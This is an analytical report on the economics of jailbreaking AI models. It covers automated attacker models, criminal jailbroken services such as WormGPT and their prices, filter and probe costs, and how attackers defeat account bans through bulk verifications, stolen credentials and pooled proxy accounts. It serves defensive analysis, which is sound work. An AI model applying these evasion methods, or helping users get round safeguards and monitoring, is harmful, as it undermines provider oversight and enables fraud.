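Few entrants may have the necessary skill, and this could matter most. If 1 person in 1,000 could break a system in an afternoon, a contest with 183 random entrants would have an 83 per cent chance of including none of them. If 1 in 100 could, the chance would still be 16 per cent. Many of the people who have broken the strongest safeguards already work for testing organisations or the developers, and may be unable to enter.

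By January 2026, Anthropic's newer filters had withstood 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The January testing had shown that people using the methods of the time would struggle, but it could not show how much time and skill an attack would take with a method none of the testers had.

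A reward also covers only the route the company asks about. Schechter's cost to break is the lowest cost over every route, including bribing an employee or stealing an account with fewer restrictions. An attacker with only query access can't use most of those routes, so a jailbreak bounty comes closer to measuring the cost to break for that attacker.

### Can AI supply the skill?

A novice could hand the search to another AI model, which can write attempts, read the replies and keep trying. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models jailbreak other models in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers' success correlated especially strongly with their scores on social-science questions,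 which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

If this pattern holds, success depends on the capability gap between the attacker model and its target. An attacker model that easily breaks today's targets will be less effective against next year's, and so will a person whose ability stays the same. But a novice can switch to a better attacker model whenever one appears, without learning anything new.

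The most capable models are hard to use this way because their safeguards may block requests for help with a jailbreak. A novice could instead use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but these models are less capable. In summer 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A novice attacking the newest closed model would therefore usually be working with a weaker model, at least until an open-weight model matches the target.

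Separate filters weaken the pattern, since they can block an exchange even after the attacker has got the target model to comply. Anthropic tested this with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per task and try again whenever a filter stopped it. SC Media reports that it succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and the company had seen no success on more complex and realistic tasks against its live system.

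Such an attack would still cost little if the figures applied to an outsider. At a success rate of 5.4 per cent, an attacker needs about 18.5 runs on average for one success, or at most 7,400 calls. These would cost $148 at 2 cents a call, although calls in long tasks usually cost more. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives about 700 calls and $14. Both estimates assume that every run has the same independent chance of success and that the provider never closes the account, which is hard to believe after thousands of calls aimed at its filters.

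Anthropic's attacker was also a version of the company's own model without refusal training, so it never declined to help. A novice wouldn't have that model, and an outsider's attacker would probably be weaker and succeed less often.

Independent tests in 2026 gave similar results. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker for Anthropic, trained on a wide range of red-teaming strategies, including techniques people had used in Gray Swan's public competitions. The attacker tried to get useful answers from Fable 5.1 to 100 harmful queries and 100 with possible legitimate uses. It succeeded on two, both from the second group. Anyone can attempt something similar with free tools. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a free toolkit to run automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with more than 7,800 harmful requests.

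So far, AI has replaced skill mainly against weaker defences. Specialists achieved the recorded successes against the strongest ones, and even AISI's automated technique needed specialists to invent it. That could change quickly if someone turned such a technique into a program that others could run, because users would need an account and some money but little understanding of how it works.

Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI says it used universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red-teaming to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. A developer can run such a search on an unreleased model for weeks without being banned or paying for API access. But because an attacker needs only one remaining weakness, the developer has to find and fix nearly every weakness that a cheap search would reveal.

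## What do jailbreaks and jailbroken services sell for?

An attacker who can't find a jailbreak may be able to get one from someone else. People post jailbreak prompts publicly, sell them individually, or sell subscriptions to jailbroken services, which pass customers' requests to a mainstream or open-weight model after bypassing or removing its safeguards. Advertised prices give some idea of what a jailbreak is worth to ordinary criminals, though they don't show that anyone paid.

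### From free prompts to paid services

Users of early chatbots openly shared jailbreak prompts for free before anyone sold them. *Do Anything Now* (2023) analysed and tested prompts that had been shared this way. Paid products appeared within five months of ChatGPT's release.

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of the paid trade, *Malla*, named after their term for a malicious application built on a language model. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand, which left 25 listings, fewer than one in 500, from 11 sellers advertising 14 malicious AI services. The researchers also found 198 chatbots on two public hosting platforms that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web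 pages for anyone who asked.

Eight of the 14 services were monthly subscriptions, priced from about $65 to $199. Two charged by the message, and two charged one-time fees of $10 and $150. The other two were jailbreak prompts, which cost 10 tokens of a forum's own currency. For comparison, a conventional computer worm was on sale for $399.

Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven services, six of which used OpenAI models. Three of these used older models that the researchers class as uncensored, so their sellers had little to bypass. The seventh used an open-weight model without safeguards.

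### How well the products worked

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 products and gave each one 31 malicious requests, three times. The table shows how often a request for malicious code produced a program that compiled, so a computer could at least run it.

| Product (2023) | Price | Requests that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% |
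| Evil-GPT | $10 once | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% |

Higher-priced products were not reliably better. DarkGPT cost 1.6 cents a message, or an average of about 2.4 cents per program that compiled. FreedomGPT cost 10 cents a message, or about 48 cents per program that compiled, 20 times as much. The chatbots on the two public platforms averaged 26 and 30 per cent, better than four of the nine paid products.

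Lin and colleagues asked the nine products for programs that would exploit two known vulnerabilities. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. In another test, 83 people judged a mixture of real and phishing emails. They recognised 78 per cent of the phishing emails generated with these products, compared with 69 per cent of those that criminals had written before such tools existed. The AI emails mostly made urgent demands for account details, which aroused readers' suspicion.

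These results reflect 2023 models. A service that forwards requests to a 2026 model should produce far better code and emails, if its jailbreak works and doesn't make the answers worse.

### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT was the best known of the early services. According to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, it appeared in June 2023 and was built on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Krebs on Security (2023) identified its maker as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who had begun adding restrictions after customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing. He closed it that summer, blaming press attention.

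WormGPT is also the only service for which Lin and colleagues report revenue. They found two cryptocurrency addresses it used and looked up the payments on the public ledgers. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or about $16,000 a month. That is a good income for one programmer, but it reflects a small number of customers for a product covered by newspapers around the world.

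The payments don't show how many people subscribed. WormGPT's listed price was €109 a month, but the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged $992 and the 57 Ether payments averaged $27. Some payments also didn't buy access. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and forum users reported the same.

FraudGPT appeared at about the same time, as a general assistant for running scams. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the current version as a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Such a wrapper is software that adds a jailbreak to each request and forwards it to somebody else's model.

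Both names remain in use, although the original products are gone. According to Rapid7, modern products called WormGPT share no code with the first one, and many are wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral. Researchers at the security company Cato told The Record that the new versions were not purpose-built models.

Listings also stay up after products stop working. Of Lin and colleagues' 25 listings, 24 were still up in March 2024, but only four of the nine products the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had failed when OpenAI retired the models they ran on. One of the three was DarkGPT, and a product with that name was for sale again in 2026. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix could not tell whether the new product was a wrapper.

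Sellers have a reason to claim that they built their own model, because customers who know a service is only a wrapper may decide they don't need it. Xanthorox, which sold for $300 a month, was supposedly an uncensored model running on private hardware. Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that it was instead sending requests to mainstream models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) confirmed that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

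ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined a newer service whose seller advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else’s API". Its website's code listed Grok as the main model, along with others that the seller rented.

At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho knew of no criminal service that ran a model it had trained from scratch. Training a competitive model takes enormous resources, while a seller can rent access to another company's model for cents. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a shift in the first half of 2026 towards packaged tools that criminals run on their own machines. Both accounts could be right, since criminals can modify and privately run an open-weight model that they didn't train.

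Some products may not be jailbroken. Experts cited in Vedomosti's December report *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) believe that buyers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models sold as special hacking AI.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Starting prices in recent adverts are much lower than in those of 2023. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports a WormGPT copycat on sale for as little as $15 a month, and Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools* reports a service that starts at $8. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes another service that the security company Sophos discovered in August.

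| Product | Advertised monthly price | Model underneath | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT-type services, 2025 | €60 to €100 | Existing models | The Record |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | $300 | Mainstream models, including Gemini | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| WormGPT copycat, June 2026 | $15 or $50 | Unknown | ReliaQuest |
| Self-described uncensored AI, August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 | Mainly Grok | ThreatDown |
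| Malware and phishing service, August 2026 | From $8 | Unknown | Paubox |
| Service that Sophos found, August 2026 | $35 to $75 | Possibly Qwen, an open-weight model | Markovic |

The cheapest subscription in Lin and colleagues' study cost about $65 a month, eight times as much as the cheapest one here. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the trend, because nobody has repeated their survey and security companies tend to write about whatever catches their attention. Rapid7 treats all such prices as indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

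Even the price of a single product can be uncertain. The service that Sophos found cost $35, $55 or $75 a month in its forum advert, but $22, $34.75 or $47.14 on its own website. The forum prices were about 59 per cent higher at every level.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that many sellers offer a free version with advertisements and charge for extra features, as legitimate software companies do. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a completely free wrapper around several commercial models. By contrast, some versions of WormGPT came with a private installation for €5,000.

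### Charging for something that anyone can copy

The price of a jailbreak prompt tends to fall towards zero because any buyer can copy and resell it. This may be why the two prompt products in Lin and colleagues' study cost only a few forum tokens, while services cost tens or hundreds of dollars.

A subscription avoids this problem because the prompt stays on the seller's server and the customer sees only the answers. The protection is weak, though. Lin and colleagues studied 198 public chatbots, 55 of which concealed their prompts, and recovered the prompts of 54 of those 55. ThreatDown obtained the complete prompt of the service it examined.

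Sellers also can't easily keep competitors out. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* concludes that wrapping a model is cheap and that a slick name attracts buyers. If the product is easy to imitate, the brand may be the seller's most valuable asset, but a criminal can't sue somebody for using it. The original WormGPT earned its maker $28,325 at the addresses the researchers found, and imitators have used the name to sell their own products ever since.

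### Why buyers get cheated

Buyers can't inspect a jailbroken service before paying, and a buyer who wants it for a crime can hardly complain to the police. Lin and colleagues paid for ten products and received seven. WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, BLACKHATGPT, took the money and sent nothing. (The seller of yet another became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.)

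Cheating also hurts honest sellers. If a working service is worth $50 a month to a buyer, and three sellers in ten deliver nothing, a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most $35. If it costs an honest seller $40 a month to serve each customer, that seller leaves the market, the share of cheats rises, and buyers offer still less. Economists call this a market for lemons. It can destroy a trade, but jailbroken services are so cheap to run that many sellers can survive on what wary buyers will pay.

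Some sellers address the problem by offering free trials. The $8 service offers 50 free queries, and the newer DarkGPT offers three. In 2023, some sellers gave free copies to forum members who would vouch for the product. In the related trade in stolen accounts for mainstream models, some sellers guarantee a free replacement if the provider bans the first account, according to 龙, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*.

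A trial shows whether a service will answer, but a novice can't tell from it whether the answers are right. The seller could also use a better model for the trial than for paying customers.

Reviews don't help buyers much. Lin and colleagues found no reports of fraud on the pages where sellers advertised, but they found complaints about four of the services elsewhere. Experienced forum users seem to have learned to be careful. Many were sceptical when the first products appeared, according to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, and a Sophos researcher told Scientific American that scammers often target beginners who want to become scammers.

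Sellers' claims about their own success are no more reliable than their claims about the product. One group using the WormGPT name says that 147 investors have given it more than $3 million, over 100 times what Lin and colleagues traced to the original WormGPT. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt the figure. Information Security Buzz reports that another variant had about 7,500 subscribers, but these people followed a messaging channel and may not have paid for the service.

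The seller of the service that ThreatDown examined claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both numbers are accurate, the average user has sent about eight messages. At the basic rate of 10 cents each, the messages would have brought in $1,840. Income could be higher because subscribers pay whether or not they use the service, but such low use suggests that most users tried it briefly and left.

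### A subscription or a search of one's own

The service that ThreatDown examined runs mainly on Grok. Its subscriptions range from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 a month for about 1,800. By comparison, FAR.AI estimated that finding a first universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain costs $206.

If *F* is the cost of finding a jailbreak, *s* the monthly subscription and *q* what the same messages would cost at the provider's own prices, then a search pays for itself after

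*F* / (*s* − *q*)

months. Assume that a query costs 2 cents, as in earlier examples. A light user would then spend $4 a month on queries instead of $12.99, and would recover the $206 in 23 months. A heavy user would spend $36 instead of $99 and recover it in a little over three.

| Months until a search pays for itself | 200 messages a month | 1,800 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker already has the search tools ($206) | 23 | 3.3 |
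| Attacker also spends $8,000 of labour on tools | 913 | 130 |
| Attacker uses a free public jailbreak that works | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is rough, because the service's code named Grok 3, an older model that may be cheaper to jailbreak than Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's jailbreaks also had to work on 75 per cent of requests, and nobody has tested whether the service's jailbreak meets that standard. But the difference between the rows is large enough that these errors wouldn't change the conclusion. At these prices, searching for a jailbreak makes no financial sense for somebody who would have to build the tools.

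A free jailbreak costs less than the subscription from the first day, if the attacker can find one that works. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) also counted more than 11,000 open models without safeguards, and anyone with suitable hardware can run one for little more than the cost of electricity. Subscribers are therefore paying for something besides the answers.

Buyers probably pay for convenience more than anything else. According to Rapid7, criminal buyers say they value convenience and perceived safety most. A subscriber doesn't have to search forums for prompts, test them, or learn to run a model. Some services also offer private support.

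Subscribers also avoid the work of replacing a jailbreak when the provider patches it. If patches came every month, a person working alone would pay $206 a month for new jailbreaks. A seller with 100 subscribers would pay the same amount, or $2.06 per subscriber. Sharing the cost this way makes short-lived jailbreaks affordable to people who couldn't keep replacing them on their own.

A subscriber to a wrapper has no account with the model's provider that could be banned. But if the provider bans the seller's account, all the customers lose access until the seller finds another, as may have happened to Xanthorox's customers when Google disabled the seller's accounts. A seller who has already collected the month's payments may not bother to restore access.

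Anonymity is the least reliable thing these services sell. The seller can usually read everything customers send, as The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* points out about one reseller. A customer who hides from Anthropic or xAI this way gives a criminal a record of their plans, which the criminal could use to blackmail them or hand to the police in return for leniency. Paying in cryptocurrency doesn't remove the risk, since Lin and colleagues could see payments to WormGPT on public ledgers.

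### What the trade reveals about demand

For more than three years, some people have kept paying for models that don't refuse, despite the fraud. Google's analysts, who follow English- and Russian-language forums, describe demand for such tools as persistent. It is much harder to say how large the demand is, or how much of it comes from people who go on to commit crimes.

Prices alone can't show how much demand there is for jailbroken services. A subscription could sell for $8 a month because few people want it, or because thousands do and competition between sellers has brought the price down to the cost of running the service.

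Lin and colleagues report that the 73 malicious chatbots on one public platform averaged 10,603 uses each, about 774,000 in total, while a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the same platform averaged 3,846. They also report that WormGPT, the most famous paid service, received 84 payments in nearly eight weeks. One person can account for many uses, and the two products were different, but the gap between uses and payments suggests that interest falls steeply when people have to pay, as the forum posts in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* also suggested.

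This isn't very encouraging, because price is not the main obstacle to serious attackers. Even a novice with $30,000 could pay for the $99 monthly subscription for 25 years.

The low prices of these services are also weak evidence of what it costs to jailbreak the strongest models. When researchers have identified the model behind a service, it has usually been an older or less protected one, so a price of $12.99 doesn't mean that anyone can jailbreak Claude Fable 5 for $12.99. ReliaQuest reports a forum discussion in which one participant called even the smartest model useless for their purposes if they couldn't get past its restrictions, and another claimed to have paid $500 for an account with fewer restrictions. Researchers who study public adverts would miss any private sale of a universal jailbreak for a leading model.

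Finally, sellers aim these products at thieves. Google found that the sellers of almost every notable tool advertised help with phishing, and the others in this trade promise malware, forged identities and fraud. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon can't assume that the same subscription will help. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and a seller whose customers want phishing emails has little reason to look for one.

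## How much do filters, bans and identity checks add?

*TRACE* divides an attacker's cost per success with a defence by the cost per success without it, so filters, bans and identity checks can be compared on the same scale.

### The defence cost ratio

Suppose an attempt on an undefended model takes 10 queries and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so an attacker needs an average of 12.5 queries per success. With a defence, an attempt takes 30 queries and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, which raises the average to 150. This is a 12-fold increase, because each success takes four times as many attempts and each attempt takes three times as many queries.

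*TRACE* trains a small open-weight model to consider the whole conversation before each reply, which cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 74.9 to 14.5 per cent. If attempts stayed the same length, each successful jailbreak would take about five times as many queries. The success rate doesn't show whether attempts also got longer, and if they did, the increase would be larger.

A defence can multiply the attacker's cost and still leave it low. At 2 cents a query, the defence in the first example raises the cost of a success from 25 cents to $3, a ratio of 12. If the attacker also spends $3.33 on checking each answer, the totals are $3.58 and $6.33, and the ratio drops to 1.8.

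The attacker can also change methods. If the defence makes the most efficient attack take 150 queries per success but leaves another at 30, the attacker switches to the other, and the number of queries needed rises only 2.4-fold. A fair test therefore compares the most efficient attack before the defence with the most efficient one after it. This is hard to do because nobody knows every attack.

The ratio also leaves out the defence's effect on legitimate users. The model in *TRACE* complied with 93.3 per cent of harmless requests on tests designed to provoke needless refusals, failing on about one in 15. A developer has to weigh such failures, and the cost of running the defence, against the extra cost to attackers.

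### What filters cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters Anthropic tested in its 2025 contests increased computation by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. If attempts took the same number of queries with and without the filters, an attacker would need about 20 times as many queries, on average, for each successful jailbreak.

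*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that needs much less computation. The older system checked the user's input and the model's output separately, so an attacker could split harmful content between them. The researchers first replaced it with a single filter that reads both together, which found more attacks but took 50 per cent more computation.

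They then saved computation by using two stages. A cheap filter reads everything, and an expensive one reads only what the first finds suspicious. If the first costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

Let *c*₂ be 1. In an early version, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10 per cent of exchanges on to it, for an average of 0.43 per exchange. The final version replaced the first filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its reply. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent of exchanges, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

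| System | Computation (previous = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Single filter reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then filter (final version) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as well as a model without safeguards would. Testers sent about 53,000 queries for each high-risk jailbreak they found against the previous generation, and 198,000 for the only one they found against the final version. At 2 cents a query, each jailbreak cost $1,070 against the previous generation and $3,960 against the final version, 3.7 times as much.

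That ratio is based on a single successful jailbreak. If the final version were no stronger than the previous generation, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and prize rules changed between tests. There is therefore stronger evidence that filters became much cheaper to run than that they became harder to beat.

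Most of the attacker's cost is labour. The tester who found the one high-risk jailbreak needed 30 hours, worth $3,000 at $100 an hour. At that wage, all 1,736 hours of testing would cost $173,600, compared with less than $4,000 for the queries. Automating the work could therefore remove most of the cost that protects the model. No tester in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two filters, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

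Filters can also raise the jailbreak tax by forcing attackers to disguise the content. Two attacks on the older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 and 32.3 per cent. If the price per answer stayed the same, each correct answer would cost 1.5 or 2.3 times as much. In Zhu and colleagues' later tests, stronger models lost far less accuracy.

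### What filters cost honest users

Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. A developer that spends $100 million a year running a model would pay about $1 million more to add the new system, compared with $23.7 million more for the 2025 version.

The company also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The previous generation in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison already refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The 0.05 per cent comes from a month-long trial on real traffic and covers every request the filter would have refused. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the rate for harmless requests may be lower.

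The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Suppose 1 per cent of requests come from chemists and biologists, and they receive all the wrongful refusals. If the overall rate were 0.05 per cent, 5 per cent of their requests would be wrongly refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

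### What bans add to a search

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that took 660,000 queries and about $330 against Anthropic's filters, and 800,000 queries and about $210 against OpenAI's. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who set off a filter that often would probably lose the account, so neither price includes the cost of getting around bans, which could be an attacker's largest expense.

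Suppose that an attack raises *F* flags, an account survives *k* of them, and a new account costs *a*. (*F* stands for flags here, not for the discovery cost.) The attacker uses up *F*/*k* accounts, so bans add

*F* · *a*/*k*

to the cost. As an invented example, take an attack that costs $330 in queries and raises 330,000 flags. If an account survives 10 flags and a new one costs $1, the attacker needs 33,000 accounts, and bans add $33,000. The total is about 100 times the cost without bans, and more than a novice's $30,000.

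| Added cost of 330,000 flags | New account costs $0.10 | $1 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account survives 100 flags | $330 | $3,300 | $165,000 |
| Account survives 10 flags | $3,300 | $33,000 | $1.65 million |
| Account survives 3 flags | $11,000 | $110,000 | $5.5 million |

The attacker also has to open the accounts. At two minutes each, 33,000 accounts would take 1,100 hours by hand, so an attack on this scale requires either software to open the accounts or a supplier to sell them.

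A provider can raise these costs by banning people sooner, but honest users set off filters too. Suppose a filter randomly flags 0.05 per cent of an honest customer's queries. A customer who sends 10,000 queries a year would get five flags a year on average. A ban after 10 flags would remove about 3 per cent of such customers each year, while a ban after three would remove about 87 per cent. The provider could have a person review each case before banning anyone, but 330,000 flags from one attacker would take a long time to review.

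Bans mainly raise the cost of finding a jailbreak. They do much less to someone who already has one that works, because a method that gets past the filters raises few flags and its user may never lose an account.

### Slower and pooled attacks

The formula assumes that flags never expire. Suppose instead that an account can raise five flags a day without ever being closed. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could then raise 330,000 flags in 66 days and pay $1,000 for accounts instead of $33,000. But the provider may patch the weakness during those 66 days.

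Pooling activity across users or accounts can help either the attacker or the provider. If a provider bans accounts based on the share of their queries that are flagged, an attacker who shares an account with ordinary users will avoid a ban for longer, because the other users' harmless queries lower that share. But the provider can also add up the flags from accounts that seem to belong to one person. If 20 linked accounts share a single allowance of *k* flags and the provider closes them all together, the attacker loses 20 accounts for every *k* flags instead of one. UK AISI recommends monitoring across many interactions, because a filter that judges each exchange separately can't detect that thousands of failed attempts belong to the same search.

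Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its replies. That averages about 670 per account. The developers bought access through commercial proxy services, which replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. One service ran a pool of more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' queries with those of unrelated customers.

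Those developers had far more money than a novice, and each query looked harmless on its own, so their accounts probably lasted longer than accounts asking about weapons would. Anthropic eventually traced all three campaigns. In one, accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. But by the time Anthropic found them, the smallest campaign had made 150,000 exchanges and the largest 13 million, while a jailbreaker may need only a few hundred answers.

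### The price of a new account

Many online services ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what suppliers charge to pass this check on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

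Some of these verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's service worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At 26 cents a try, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first supplier and at most 29 cents from the second. The success rates differ largely because platforms have learned to recognise and block many of the cheapest phone numbers.

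Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". At 29 cents each, the 33,000 accounts in the invented example would cost $9,570, which a novice could afford. At the Japanese price they would cost about $163,000, but an attacker would only need to pay the price in the cheapest country whose numbers the provider accepts.

These averages cover social networks, shops and many other services, so an account with an AI company may cost more. API customers usually need a means of payment as well as a phone number. Governments can also affect the price. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of phone cards behind much of this trade. After Russia banned registrations by third parties, suppliers stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling those for other countries.

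### Stolen and resold access

Some attackers use other people's accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network called Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' exposed login credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's. They then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for producing forbidden material such as sexual images of celebrities.

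A ban costs an attacker less when the account is stolen, because the victim pays for the queries and loses the account. The thief's only expense is finding another set of credentials. If the victim has passed an identity check, the thief may benefit from that too.

Microsoft responded in December 2024 by suing ten unidentified people, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the network depended on. Members began to speculate about who the defendants were, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 the company named four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

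Microsoft considers this reaction evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". It shows that members feared exposure, but not how many people stopped, and some of them responded by posting the lawyers' personal details online. A lawsuit also costs a provider far more than closing an account, so providers can sue only a few large operations.

Other suppliers exploit free plans. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI websites and apps into an API. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93 per cent of the projects had appeared in 2026. About 19 per cent of the 1,588 routes to a model could choose or switch between several accounts, which lets users combine their free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly forbade at least one of the practices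 involved.

The study covers people taking free computation and excludes misuse that consists only of producing forbidden content. But the same software would lower a jailbreaker's costs, since it makes queries free and handles some of the account management. An attacker would also be one of many users. The best-known project had more than 75,000 stars, which people on the code-sharing site GitHub use to bookmark projects they like, and most of those people presumably wanted free help with ordinary work.

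Honest users also pay for resold access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links the market in discounted, unauthorised access to high official prices and to regional restrictions, which shut out students and researchers in places such as China. The paper examines deceptive claims about which model these services run. An attacker who buys access this way may therefore spend weeks on a jailbreak for the wrong model.

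### Identity checks

An identity check makes replacement accounts harder to get and gives the provider a name to report to the police. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, OpenAI announced government ID checks in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its latest models through the API. Anthropic followed in 2026. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that only some users would have to take part.

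Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes take a live photograph of their face. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital licences or temporary paper documents, which excludes some honest people who have nothing else. An outside firm, Persona, holds the documents and photographs. Users get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic to review their case. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data.

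A good identity check could stop a search for a jailbreak that uses up thousands of accounts. No reliable survey gives the price of a verified account with a leading AI company, but one forum participant claimed to have paid $500 for a less restricted account. At that price, 33,000 accounts would cost $16.5 million, if that many people would sell their identities. Someone who already has a working jailbreak needs only one account, which would cost $500. A person who uses their own passport would pay nothing, but every query would be linked to their name.

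Most users never face the identity check, which is its largest gap. Anthropic requires it only for a few uses and as part of routine account checks, so an attacker whose target is available without verification still pays only for an ordinary account. Checking everyone would close that gap but would also burden other customers. If a million customers each spent five minutes on the check, and their time was worth $20 an hour, they would lose about $1.7 million worth of time, not counting the losses from customers who failed or left.

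### Trusted access

Developers can also use identity checks to relax safeguards for people they trust. A security researcher testing a company's defences asks many of the same questions as a criminal, so a strict filter blocks both. If the developer can identify the researcher, it can keep the filter strict for strangers without losing the researcher as a customer.

OpenAI launched a programme of this kind for cybersecurity in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added more levels. The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak and has two levels of approval, Blue and Red. Both reduce refusals on some models but keep some safeguards. Individuals can apply for Blue, which covers models such as GPT-6 Sol. Normally, only approved organisations can get Red, which they need for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.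 The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or share their access, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Individual applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government document. The key makes an approved account much harder to steal than the accounts that Storm-2139 exploited, but someone who loses every login method and recovery key may be locked out permanently.

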